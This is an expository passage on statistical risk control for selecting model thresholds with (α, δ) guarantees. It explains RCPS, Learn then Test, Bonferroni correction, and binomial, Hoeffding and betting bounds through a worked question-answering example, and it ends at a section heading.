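# Selecting a predictor with a risk guarantee: monotone risk control and Bonferroni-corrected Learn then Test

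## Picking one predictor from many with held-out data

In machine learning, risk control is a set of statistical methods for choosing the settings of a trained model so that its average error on future cases stays below a chosen limit with a known probability. Most trained models have such settings. For example, an image classifier has a confidence cut-off below which a person makes the decision, and a language model has a temperature that controls how varied its answers are. Changing a setting changes the outputs but not the trained model itself, so each setting is in effect a different predictor.

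Developers usually choose between settings by trying each one on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training, and keeping the one that performs best. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, call this best-effort tuning and accept that it improves average performance. But if the developer also wants to state how large the chosen setting's error can be, the same examples have been used both to choose the setting and to measure its error, and the measured error tends to be too low.

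Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets (RCPS) and Learn then Test (LTT), both from 2021, address this problem in different ways. They share a few definitions, which are easiest to follow with an example.

### The running example

Suppose a model answers questions and gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer wants it to answer only when the score reaches some threshold, and to decline otherwise. The threshold is the tunable parameter, λ, and a higher λ makes the model decline more often. The developer considers 100 candidate thresholds, from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01. These thresholds form the grid, Λ, of size N = 100, and the 100 predictors they produce form a family.

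The developer must fix the grid before looking at the data used to choose among the candidates. The grid can be evenly spaced, like the 200 points between 0 and 1 in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). It can also be based on separate data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of an image classifier that either answers or abstains, takes up to 21 thresholds for each scoring method from the distribution of scores on a separate set of 1,000 images.

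The calibration set, which is the held-out data used to pick the predictor, consists here of n = 1,000 questions, with each of the model's answers graded right or wrong. These questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions the model will meet later. Independence is easy to lose, for example when the data include several answers to the same problem. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) used a pool with an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem were correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.45, where 0 would mean no correlation). By the usual formula for clustered samples, 1 + (4.74 − 1) × 0.45, an average over such a pool has about 2.7 times the variance of an average over the same number of independent answers. An average over 1,000 of these answers is therefore about as precise as an average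 over 370 independent ones.

For each question the loss is 1 if the model gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. A right answer costs nothing, and neither does declining. The risk of a candidate is its expected loss on a future question:

R(λ) = E[L(λ; X, Y)],

where X is the question, Y the correct answer and L the loss. Nobody can observe this number directly. The developer can compute the empirical risk, R̂(λ), which is the average loss over the 1,000 calibration questions. A candidate that gives 84 wrong answers there has an empirical risk of 0.084.

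This average runs over all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of them wrong, its empirical risk is 0.08. Its error rate on the 400 answered questions is 0.20, which is an estimate of the selective risk, the error rate among answered cases only. Which risk a developer should control depends on the application. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) controls the average over all cases for voice assistants and similar agents, where a classifier guesses what the user wants and the system replays a stored response if the classifier is confident enough. The loss counts each replay of the wrong response.

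### The guarantee and its limits

The user chooses two numbers in advance. The risk limit α is the highest risk the user will accept, here 0.10. The failure probability δ, also 0.10 here, is the accepted chance that the selection goes wrong. If λ̂ stands for the candidate that the procedure selects, the (α, δ) guarantee is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) base their definition of a risk-controlling prediction on this inequality. They add that no method can control every risk at every limit, and that a procedure should return nothing when it cannot meet the user's limit.

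The probability is over the draw of the calibration set. If a thousand developers had the same model and the same grid, but each collected their own 1,000 graded questions, then on average at least 900 of them would end up with a threshold whose true risk is 0.10 or less. The rest would have unlucky samples, and they could not tell this from the samples themselves. The guarantee limits how often the true risk exceeds 0.10, but not by how much. The error rate per question is closer to α than to δ.

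Because the risk is an average, the guarantee does not extend to single cases or subgroups. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with two groups of people, A and B, who make up 90% and 10% of the population. With the same split in the running example, a model that always answers, and is always right for group A and always wrong for group B, has a risk of exactly 0.10. It meets the limit but is useless to group B. A developer who knows the groups can calibrate separately for each, but needs enough examples from each.

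The guarantee also no longer holds when the distribution of cases changes. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that reads MRI scans, calibrated on half infants and half adults and then deployed where only 5% of patients are infants. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that only the calibration data and the future data have to come from the same distribution, so a mismatch with the training data doesn't break the guarantee. A model trained on poor data or data from a different distribution will have higher risks, and the calibration set will reflect that.

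The selected candidate need not be the best one, and its measured error on a test set can differ from both the limit and the true risk. In Gogulapati's experiment, the limit was 5% selective risk and the calibration set had 1,000 images. The rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the classifier's probabilities are, accepted 84.82% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong, well below the limit. On another batch of test images, the observed error could exceed the true risk, or even the limit, without violating the guarantee.

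### Why the best-looking candidate misleads

Suppose 100 candidates each have a true risk of 0.12, above the limit of 0.10, and their errors are independent of one another. On 1,000 calibration questions, each candidate gives 120 wrong answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. A candidate looks acceptable if its empirical risk is 0.10 or less, which means 100 or fewer wrong answers. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of this is 2.66% for any one candidate. The probability that none of the 100 candidates looks acceptable is (1 − 0.0266)^100, or 6.7%. In the other 93.3% of calibration sets, at least one candidate looks acceptable, and a developer who deploys it breaks a limit that was supposed to be broken at most 10% of the time.

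For a single candidate chosen in advance, an empirical risk of 0.10 would be decent evidence against a true risk of 0.12. Picking the best of 100 results undermines that evidence, because the best result is likely to be a lucky one. Farzaneh and Simeone give a general formula for this effect. If each of K independent tests has a probability δ of a false pass, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − δ)^K. For 50 tests with δ = 1%, this is 39.5%.

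Adding a safety margin to each candidate does not solve this problem. Suppose the developer computes an upper confidence bound for each candidate and picks any candidate whose bound is at most 0.10. Each bound is above the candidate's true risk with probability at least 90%, so a single bad candidate passes at most 10% of the time. But if 100 independent bad candidates each have a 10% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.9^100, or about 99.997%.

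Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, study this shortcut, which they call greedy calibration. Their candidates are cut-offs for enrolling cancer patients in a study of milder treatment, where the protocol might allow at most a 10% chance of an adverse event within three months. They show that with L candidates, the failure probability can rise in the worst case from δ to min(Lδ, 1). They consider this worst case pessimistic because the estimates at neighbouring cut-offs tend to be correlated, but in their experiments greedy calibration still did not reliably keep the failure probability at or below δ.

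Neighbouring thresholds move together in the running example too. The model repeats every wrong answer it gives at threshold 0.70 when the threshold is 0.60, so the empirical risk never rises as λ increases. Suppose the developer picks the least cautious threshold with an empirical risk of 0.10 or less, without any margin. Suppose also that the most cautious threshold that breaks the limit has a true risk of 0.101. If its empirical risk is above 0.10, so is that of every lower threshold, and the developer's choice is safe. If its empirical risk is 0.10 or less, the developer picks it or a lower threshold, and all of these break the limit. The procedure therefore fails exactly as often as this one threshold looks acceptable, which is about 48% of the time. That is still nearly five times the accepted rate, but it doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

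Farzaneh and Simeone also measured the problem on real images. They fitted 12 versions of a simple classifier to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and set both α and δ to 0.2. Over 100 random splits of the data, the version with the lowest empirical risk broke the limit in 53% of runs, against 3% for Learn then Test. Both rules choose the version with the lowest empirical risk, but Learn then Test considers only versions that pass its test. The version with the lowest empirical risk is always the first to pass, so the two rules make the same choice whenever any version passes. The gap therefore comes entirely from runs where the evidence was too weak for Learn then Test to certify any version, so it made no choice.

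### Two remedies

As in the calculation with thresholds 0.60 and 0.70, the developer can use a known structure of the family. The most important such structure is monotone risk, meaning risk that never rises as λ moves toward the cautious end. When risk is monotone, all the bad candidates lie on the less cautious side of a single boundary. The developer can start from the most cautious candidate, move step by step toward the less cautious ones, and stop before the first one whose upper confidence bound exceeds α. This scan can select a bad candidate only if it passes the first bad one it meets, and an ordinary 90% bound limits the chance of that to 10%, however many candidates there are. RCPS uses this approach. It requires monotone risk, and some natural risks are not monotone. Angelopoulos and Bates note that a model's accuracy among the cases it answers need not improve steadily with the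 threshold, because a higher threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones.

The alternative is to correct for the number of candidates, without assuming anything about the shape of the family. Learn then Test treats each candidate as a separate hypothesis, "the risk of this candidate exceeds α", and certifies the candidate only if the calibration data give strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the failure probability δ equally among the candidates. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.10, each must pass at level 0.001. The probability of certifying any candidate whose risk exceeds α is then at most 0.10, however the candidates depend on one another. Because the test is stricter, a good candidate needs more data, or a risk further below α, to pass. The developer may choose freely among the certified candidates, even by looking at the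 same calibration data again. Other methods fall between these two, such as testing candidates at the full level δ in an order the developer fixed in advance.

### Origins

Guarantees of this form, which limit a population quantity with a stated probability, go back at least to the tolerance regions of the 1940s. A tolerance region is a range computed from a sample that contains at least a stated share of the population with a stated probability. In 1941, Samuel Wilks asked how large a sample must be for its smallest and largest values to form such a range. *Wilks Tolerance Limit Sample Sizes* describes a way to solve his equation for this sample size, which holds for any continuous population. For a share of 90% and a probability of 90%, which correspond to α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the sample needs 38 observations.

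Conformal prediction, a related line of work, began in the late 1990s with Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others. It produces sets of plausible answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate, averaged over both calibration sets and future cases. RCPS, which first appeared in January 2021, has the high-probability guarantee of tolerance regions, but for any loss that shrinks as the set grows, not just for missing the true answer. Learn then Test, by mostly the same researchers, followed in October 2021. It removed the requirement that risk be monotone by using methods from multiple testing, such as Bonferroni's correction, which dates from the 1930s.

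Later papers do not always distinguish monotone risk control from Bonferroni-corrected Learn then Test. Basu, for example, describes a Bonferroni correction over all thresholds as the standard form of RCPS, although the bound Bates and colleagues use has no term for the number of candidates.

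## Confidence bounds and p-values for a single candidate

Both RCPS and Learn then Test start from a valid statement about one candidate that the developer fixed before looking at the calibration data. Suppose the developer in the running example commits to the threshold 0.70 in advance, and the model then answers 84 of the 1,000 calibration questions wrong. The empirical risk is 0.084, below the limit of 0.10. But a candidate with a true risk of exactly 0.10 gives 84 or fewer wrong answers in about 5% of calibration sets, so the result could be due to chance. RCPS quantifies this uncertainty with an upper confidence bound, and Learn then Test uses a p-value.

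### Two forms of the same test

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, gives the simplest version of both. It covers any loss between 0 and 1. For a fixed candidate, the probability that the empirical risk falls below the true risk by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for x gives a margin, and adding the margin to the empirical risk gives an upper confidence bound:

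R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, the margin is about 0.034. The bound for the developer's candidate is 0.118, which is too high. A bound below 0.10 requires an empirical risk below about 0.066, which means at most 66 wrong answers.

The p-value comes from the same inequality. If the true risk were α or more, the probability of an empirical risk as low as R̂ would be at most

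p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²),

as long as R̂ is below α. Otherwise p = 1. For 84 wrong answers p is 0.60, for 67 it is 0.113, and for 66 it is 0.099. It drops to δ at the same count at which the upper bound drops to α, because "R̂ plus the margin is at most α" and "p is at most δ" are the same inequality, rearranged.

Bates and colleagues state this link in general form. Let g(t; R) be an upper limit on the probability that a candidate with true risk R has an empirical risk of t or less. Then g(R̂; α) is a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the risk is at least α. The upper confidence bound is the largest R for which g(R̂; R) is at least δ, which is the highest risk not rejected at level δ. Apart from ties, this bound is below α exactly when the hypothesis that the risk is at least α is rejected at level δ. It is below the true risk only when the true risk itself is rejected, which happens with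 probability at most δ.

A developer can therefore convert any bound of this kind into a p-value, and vice versa. The amount of evidence needed depends on the inequality used to derive them.

### Exact and near-exact tests

The simple Hoeffding bound is loose when the risk is small. Its margin must be valid for every loss between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which has the largest possible variance, 0.25. A loss that is 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of only 0.09.

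For a 0/1 loss, the developer doesn't need an inequality at all, because the number of errors S follows a binomial distribution. The p-value is the probability of S or fewer errors at a risk of exactly α:

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ S).

Checking the risk α is enough because, as Farzaneh and Simeone point out, a higher risk only makes a small number of errors less likely. The matching upper bound is Clopper–Pearson, from 1934. For 84 wrong answers the p-value is 0.049 and the bound is 0.096, so the exact test certifies the candidate that simple Hoeffding did not certify. According to *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026), the Clopper–Pearson bound is never above the Hoeffding bound.

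The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, not exactly 1 − δ as Basu says, because errors come in whole numbers. In the running example, a candidate passes the test with at most 87 wrong answers, and one with a risk of exactly 0.10 does so in about 9.2% of calibration sets. Allowing 88 would push this probability above the 10% limit.

Some losses take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of facts in an answer that are wrong. For these, Bates and colleagues combine two inequalities. One is a sharper version of Hoeffding's, and the other, due to Vidmantas Bentkus, limits the probability of a low average to e (about 2.718) times the corresponding binomial probability. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use in Learn then Test, is the smaller of the two for an empirical risk below α:

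p = min( exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), e·P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) ),

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Taking the smaller of two p-values usually makes false passes more likely. Here both are upper limits on the same probability, so the smaller one is an upper limit too.

In the running example, with α = δ = 0.10, the three tests compare as follows.

| Test | p-value for 84 wrong answers | Upper bound for 84 wrong answers | Most wrong answers that pass |
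|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.60 | 0.118 | 66 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.13 | 0.101 | 82 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.049 | 0.096 | 87 |

The gap grows for strict limits and small samples. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), which studies classifiers that may decline to label a signal, calculates how many cases each test needs when there are no errors. Simple Hoeffding needs ln(1/δ)/(2α²) cases, while the exact test needs ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − α)), about 2α times as many. For α = δ = 0.10, Hoeffding needs 116 cases and the exact test needs 22.

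### Betting on the risk

The exact test is the right choice for 0/1 losses. For losses in between, the variance can be far below that of a 0/1 loss with the same mean, and the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula has no term for it. Empirical Bernstein bounds do. With σ̂ as the standard deviation of the calibration losses, the version that Bates and colleagues test is

R̂⁺ = R̂ + σ̂√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

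When σ̂ is small, the middle term nearly vanishes, but the last term doesn't depend on the variance and is about 0.007 in the running example. With 0/1 losses, a candidate in that example could have at most 72 wrong answers and still pass under this bound, fewer than under Hoeffding–Bentkus.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different route, and Bates and colleagues adapt it to risk control. Imagine a gambler who bets that the risk of a candidate is below α. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the calibration cases one at a time. Before each case, the gambler chooses a stake ν between 0 and 1, using only the losses seen so far. Then the loss L comes in, and the wealth is multiplied by

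1 + ν(α − L).

With α = 0.10 and a stake of 0.2, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.82. If the true risk is exactly 0.10, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. If the true risk is higher, the gambler loses on average. By an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ in a fair or unfavourable game is at most δ. So if the wealth reaches 10, the developer can certify the candidate at δ = 0.10.

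To get an upper confidence bound, the developer replays the game with other values in place of α. Raising the value never lowers any factor, so the wealth passes 10 for all values above some point, which is the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound.

The method adapts to the variance through its stakes. Bates and colleagues set the stake for case i to √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n·σ̂²)), capped at 1, where σ̂² is a running estimate of the variance from earlier cases. When the losses vary little, the stakes are large and the wealth grows quickly. In an extreme example, a graded loss equals 0.09 on every case and α = 0.10. The estimated variance shrinks, the stake reaches its cap after about 80 cases, and the wealth passes 10 after about 260. Simple Hoeffding would need about 11,500 cases to certify the same candidate.

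Because the stakes depend on earlier cases, the result can change with the order of the data. A developer who tried several orders and kept the best would break the guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* instead fixes 22 orders in advance for its betting test and uses the least favorable one, which has the lowest final wealth.

All of these tests need a loss with a known upper limit. Bates and colleagues show that if a loss can be arbitrarily large, any bound that is valid for every such distribution must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. A very rare but enormous loss can dominate the true average and still be missing from almost every sample. For unbounded losses, they use an inequality by Pinelis and Utev, which needs a limit on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

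### Simulations and a rule of thumb

Bates and colleagues compared five bounds on simulated losses with known means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Some losses were 0/1 and others came from Beta distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The calibration sets had between 100 and 10,000 cases, with one million replicates per setting. For each bound, they recorded how often it was above the true mean, and the median gap between the two.

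The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound had the smallest gap for all the Beta losses. For 0/1 losses it did about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus, though Hoeffding–Bentkus was tighter more often, especially for small means or a small δ. Simple Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein were never the tightest on 0/1 losses. The researchers recommend Waudby-Smith–Ramdas for graded losses and the exact binomial bound for 0/1 losses.

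The fifth bound, based on the central limit theorem, treats the average loss as normally distributed and adds 1.28 standard errors to it for δ = 0.10. It often falls below the true mean when that mean is small. For example, if a 0/1 loss has a risk of 0.001, a sample of 100 cases contains no errors about 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation and the bound are then both 0, so the bound covers the true risk in less than 10% of samples instead of the intended 90%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is only about 63%. Even in the running example, where errors are common, this bound would accept a candidate with 88 wrong answers. A candidate with a risk of exactly 0.10 gets 88 or fewer wrong about 11% of the time, which is more than the allowed 10%.

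Bates and colleagues call a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. Their rule of thumb, derived from the same simulations, is about 1,000 cases for a risk limit of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001.

These numbers are too low for 0/1 losses with strict limits. By the normal approximation, a bound within 10% of the true risk needs about 1,500 cases at a risk of 0.1, 16,000 at 0.01 and 164,000 at 0.001. A developer who wants to limit rare yes-or-no failures should expect to need far more data than the rule gives, or to accept a candidate whose risk is well below the limit.

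The failure probability matters much less than the risk limit. In the simple Hoeffding bound, the margin grows with the square root of ln(1/δ), so reducing δ from 0.10 to 0.001 increases the margin only from 0.034 to 0.059. The Bonferroni correction, which tests each candidate at level δ/N, relies on this slow growth.

### Selective risk uses only the accepted cases

If the developer wants to limit the error rate among the questions the model answers, the declined questions carry no information about that rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore compute the empirical risk on the answered questions alone and apply the exact binomial test. Given the number of answered questions, the errors among them follow a binomial distribution, so the test is valid with that number in place of n. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering with large general-purpose models, offers both Clopper–Pearson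 and Hoeffding versions of its upper bound.

The effective sample shrinks as the threshold rises. For a selective risk limit of 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the exact test allows the following numbers of errors.

| Accepted cases | Most errors that pass | Highest error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87 | 8.7% |
| 400 | 31 | 7.8% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 22 | 0 | 0% |

A threshold with 21 or fewer accepted cases fails the test even if none of them are errors. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted answers, but it also leaves fewer accepted cases, so the error rate must be lower to pass. For example, a threshold with 6 errors in 100 accepted cases fails, while one with 87 errors in 1,000 passes.

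This is why studies of selective risk often drop the most extreme thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who calibrated an image classifier on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, left out any threshold with fewer than 25 accepted images. A loose bound increases the number of accepted cases needed. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* uses a calibration set of 200 cases and corrects for many candidates by reducing δ to δ/200. Simple Hoeffding then cannot certify a limit of 0.10 even for a perfect classifier, because it would need about 380 accepted cases without an error, while the exact test needs 73.

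### The choice of bound for language models

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* also measures how much the choice of bound matters. It covers eight datasets, with tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, and six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each of its 716 configurations combines a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a limit on selective risk between 0.05 and 0.20. For each configuration, the procedure scans for a threshold that it can certify with δ = 0.10, using the same scan for every bound.

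Simple Hoeffding certified a threshold in 51 configurations, empirical Bernstein in 72 and a betting test in 80. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. Every bound certified only a small share of configurations because the models were often wrong, with average risk ranging from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another. The choice of bound mattered most when data were scarce. With only 10% of the data used for calibration, the betting test certified 4.2% of configurations, compared with 1.9% for empirical Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding.

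The order changed at looser limits. With a limit of 0.30, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, the betting test 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. In one case, a model answered 222 trivia questions with an error rate of 21.6%. The Hoeffding bound was 0.298, just below the limit, and the empirical Bernstein bound was 0.316. A 0/1 loss has a fairly high variance at this error rate, so the variance term does little to tighten the Bernstein bound, and the formula's last term adds 0.03.

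An appendix adds Hoeffding–Bentkus, which certified 94 configurations at the strict limits, including every one that the other three had certified. Some of its advantage over Hoeffding arises because the study uses ln(2/δ) in the Hoeffding margin, where a one-sided bound needs only ln(1/δ), which makes the margin 14% wider. Over five random splits, 6 of the 479 cases certified by Hoeffding–Bentkus exceeded the limit on test data, compared with 1 of 261 for Hoeffding. Both rates are far below the accepted 10%. For the question-answering and classification tasks, where the loss is 0/1, the exact binomial test would be tighter still.

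## Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets: one scan under monotone risk

Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets (RCPS) pick a threshold from the calibration data using the upper confidence bound for a single candidate, at the full level δ. This is safe only because the method assumes monotone risk.

### The assumptions

Bates and colleagues designed RCPS for predictors that return a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. For example, an image classifier may return every label to which it gives an estimated probability of at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0.2 the set contains only labels with a probability of 80% or more, and at λ = 1 it contains every label. If T_λ(x) is the set for input x, the first assumption is that the sets are nested, meaning that they can only grow with λ:

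λ₁ < λ₂ implies T_λ₁(x) ⊆ T_λ₂(x).

The loss L(y, S) measures how bad the set S is when the correct answer is y. It must not rise when the set grows:

S ⊆ S′ implies L(y, S) ≥ L(y, S′).

The method also requires a most cautious setting, λmax, whose risk is zero. A setting that always predicts the set of all labels meets this condition if the loss counts only missing labels, because that set cannot miss any.

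The running example fits these assumptions if declining a question counts as returning the set of all possible answers, which is never wrong. Raising the threshold replaces some single answers with this full set but never does the reverse. A setting that declines every question has zero risk.

The guarantee holds for any nested family, but some families have much larger sets than others. Suppose each label has a fixed loss for missing it. Bates and colleagues prove that if the model's probabilities are exact, ranking labels by loss times probability gives the smallest average set for a given risk. In their MRI example, the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal scan. A stroke with probability 1% then scores 1, while a normal scan with probability 90% scores 0.09, so the stroke enters the set first.

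### Monotone on every case, or only on average

Together, the nested sets and the loss condition make the loss monotone for each question, meaning that a larger λ never increases it. The risk is the average loss, so it is monotone too.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose λ is the number of reasoning steps a model takes before it answers. On 1,000 questions, going from 10 to 20 steps might correct 45 wrong answers and make 15 right answers wrong. The loss rises on those 15 questions, but the average loss falls by 0.03.

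The theorem behind RCPS requires only the average loss to be monotone. Its general form, which Bates and colleagues put in an appendix, assumes that the risk R(λ) never rises with λ, that it is at most α for some λ, and that each λ has a valid upper confidence bound on its risk. It assumes nothing about prediction sets. The standard proof of conformal risk control, a related method that limits the risk on average over calibration sets, has the stricter requirement that the loss be monotone on every case.

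Even so, monotonicity on every case is much easier to justify than monotone average risk, because a developer can establish it from the definition of the loss, as with declined questions. Monotone average risk depends on the whole population, which nobody observes in full, so a steadily decreasing calibration curve is only evidence for it.

### The rule and its proof

RCPS selects the smallest λ such that the upper confidence bound is below α there and at every larger λ:

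λ̂ = inf { λ ∈ Λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for all λ′ ≥ λ }.

On a grid, this is the step-by-step scan from the most cautious candidate, and the selected candidate is the last one that passed.

The condition on every larger λ is needed because some bounds can rise even when no loss does. Suppose 1,000 cases all have a loss of 0.09, and a slightly larger λ reduces one of these losses to 0. The average falls, but because the losses now vary, the empirical Bernstein bound at δ = 0.10 rises from 0.0970 to 0.0971. The simple Hoeffding bound adds the same margin at every λ, so it cannot rise with λ if the loss is monotone on every case. The rule then selects the smallest λ whose empirical risk is below α minus the margin.

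The proof depends on a single point. Let λ* be the smallest λ whose true risk is at most α. If the risk is continuous in λ, and some λ has a risk above α, then R(λ*) = α exactly. Now suppose the rule selects a λ̂ that breaks the limit:

1. R(λ̂) > α, and the risk never rises with λ, so λ̂ < λ*.
2. The rule selects λ̂ only if the bound is below α at every larger λ, including λ*. So R̂⁺(λ*) < α.
3. Since α = R(λ*), the bound at λ* is below the true risk at λ*.

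The position of λ* depends on the population and not on the calibration set. Nobody knows where it is, but it is as fixed as a candidate that the developer chose in advance, so the ordinary bound applies to it:

P(R(λ̂) > α) ≤ P(R̂⁺(λ*) < R(λ*)) ≤ δ.

On a finite grid, the risk jumps from one candidate to the next and may never equal α. The most cautious candidate whose risk exceeds α then takes the place of λ*. The scan can select a candidate with risk above α only if it accepts this one, which again requires the bound to be below the true risk at a fixed point.

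The number of candidates does not appear in the proof, so the guarantee is the same for a grid of 100,000 thresholds as for a grid of 100. With many thresholds, the bound may well fall below the true risk somewhere on the grid in more than 10% of calibration sets. Most of these errors do no harm. If a threshold's true risk is within the limit, the developer can use it even if its bound is too low. If a threshold is well beyond λ*, its bound matters only if the scan gets that far.

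Monotone risk also lets the developer tighten the threshold later without a new test, because if λ̂ meets the limit, so does every more cautious λ. Bates and colleagues wrote that without monotonicity they would need a guarantee that holds at all values of λ at once. That is a stronger guarantee than a scan of a finite grid in a fixed order requires.

If no candidate passes, for example because the calibration set is too small, the developer can still use λmax, which has zero risk by definition. In the running example, this means declining every question.

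### The scan in the running example

Suppose the 1,000 calibration questions give the following invented results, with α = δ = 0.10 and the exact binomial bound.

| Threshold λ | Wrong answers | Empirical risk | Upper bound | Below 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.021 | 0.0281 | yes |
| 0.80 | 52 | 0.052 | 0.0622 | yes |
| 0.70 | 84 | 0.084 | 0.0964 | yes |
| 0.69 | 87 | 0.087 | 0.0995 | yes |
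| 0.68 | 91 | 0.091 | 0.1038 | no |
| 0.60 | 118 | 0.118 | 0.1321 | no |

The scan starts at 1.00, passes every threshold down to 0.69 and stops at 0.68. The developer deploys 0.69. The threshold 0.68 may be safe, since its empirical risk is only 0.091, but 1,000 questions are not enough to show it.

Suppose again that 0.66 is the most cautious threshold whose true risk is above the limit, and that its true risk is 0.101. The scan selects a threshold with risk above the limit only if the model gives at most 87 wrong answers at 0.66. This happens in about 7.6% of calibration sets, compared with 48% without a safety margin.

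### Which risks are monotone

| Risk | Monotone in λ? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage: the set misses the correct answer | Yes | A larger set cannot lose an answer that a smaller one contains |
| Missed labels: the share of an item's correct labels that the set misses | Yes | Adding labels can only find more of the correct ones |
| Wrong answers, averaged over all questions | Yes | Declining more questions can only remove errors |
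| False discovery rate: the average share of returned labels that are wrong | Not in general | Adding a label changes both the number of wrong labels and the total |
| Selective risk: the error rate among answered questions | Not in general | A higher threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones |
| Intersection-over-union, for outlining objects | No | An outline can be too small or too large |
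| Any risk that depends on two thresholds | Usually no single order | Neither of two settings need be the more cautious one |

Lowering the cut-off never increases the share of correct labels missed, but it can increase the share of returned labels that are wrong. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a ball, and the model gives the scores cat 0.9, dog 0.8, tree 0.6 and ball 0.5. As the cut-off falls, the labels enter the set in this order. The share of correct labels missed goes from 1 to 1/2, stays at 1/2 and drops to 0. The share of returned labels that are wrong goes from 1 to 1/2, up to 2/3 and back to 1/2. Averaged over many photographs, this second share often changes much more smoothly, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the false discovery rate as possibly "nearly monotone". The open-source library MAPIE treats the two risks differently for models that assign several labels.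 According to its guide, *Getting started with risk control*, it uses RCPS to control recall, the share of correct labels found, and Learn then Test to control precision, the share of returned labels that are correct.

Intersection-over-union is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two cover together. For a 100-pixel tumour, a 50-pixel prediction inside it scores 0.50. A 120-pixel prediction that covers 90 of the tumour's pixels scores 90/130, or 0.69. A 400-pixel prediction that covers the whole tumour scores 0.25. The best setting is in the middle, so a scan has no cautious end to start from.

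Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two thresholds, in which a classifier flags inputs unlike its training data and returns a set of labels for the rest. One threshold controls the flagging and the other controls the size of the sets. A setting that flags more inputs but returns smaller sets is neither more nor less cautious than one that flags fewer inputs but returns larger sets. Miscoverage is also measured only on the unflagged inputs, so it can rise or fall as more inputs are flagged.

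The denominator of selective risk also changes with the threshold. Suppose the model answers 100 of 1,000 questions at threshold 0.60 and gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes 20 questions, 19 of which the model had answered correctly. The model now answers 80 and gets 9 wrong, an error rate of 11.25%. The risk averaged over all 1,000 questions still falls, from 0.010 to 0.009.

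*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) rewrites selective risk as an ordinary average over all questions, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and α for declining. As long as the model answers some questions, this average is at most α exactly when the selective risk is. This form shows why the risk isn't monotone. When a higher threshold makes the model decline a question, the loss falls from 1 to α if the model would have got it wrong and rises from 0 to α if it would have got it right. In the example, with α = 0.10, the average rises from 0.100 to 0.101.

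Some methods for selective risk also use the RCPS condition on every larger λ. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) starts from a similar average and replaces its value at each threshold with the highest value at that threshold or any higher one. This excludes isolated thresholds that look safe only because of a lucky sample. The adjusted curve is monotone by construction, but the true selective risk is not, so the RCPS proof above doesn't apply directly. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* doesn't impose this condition. It treats every calibration score as a candidate threshold and takes the least cautious one that passes, regardless of which others fail, so it must correct for the number of candidates.

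### The 2021 experiments

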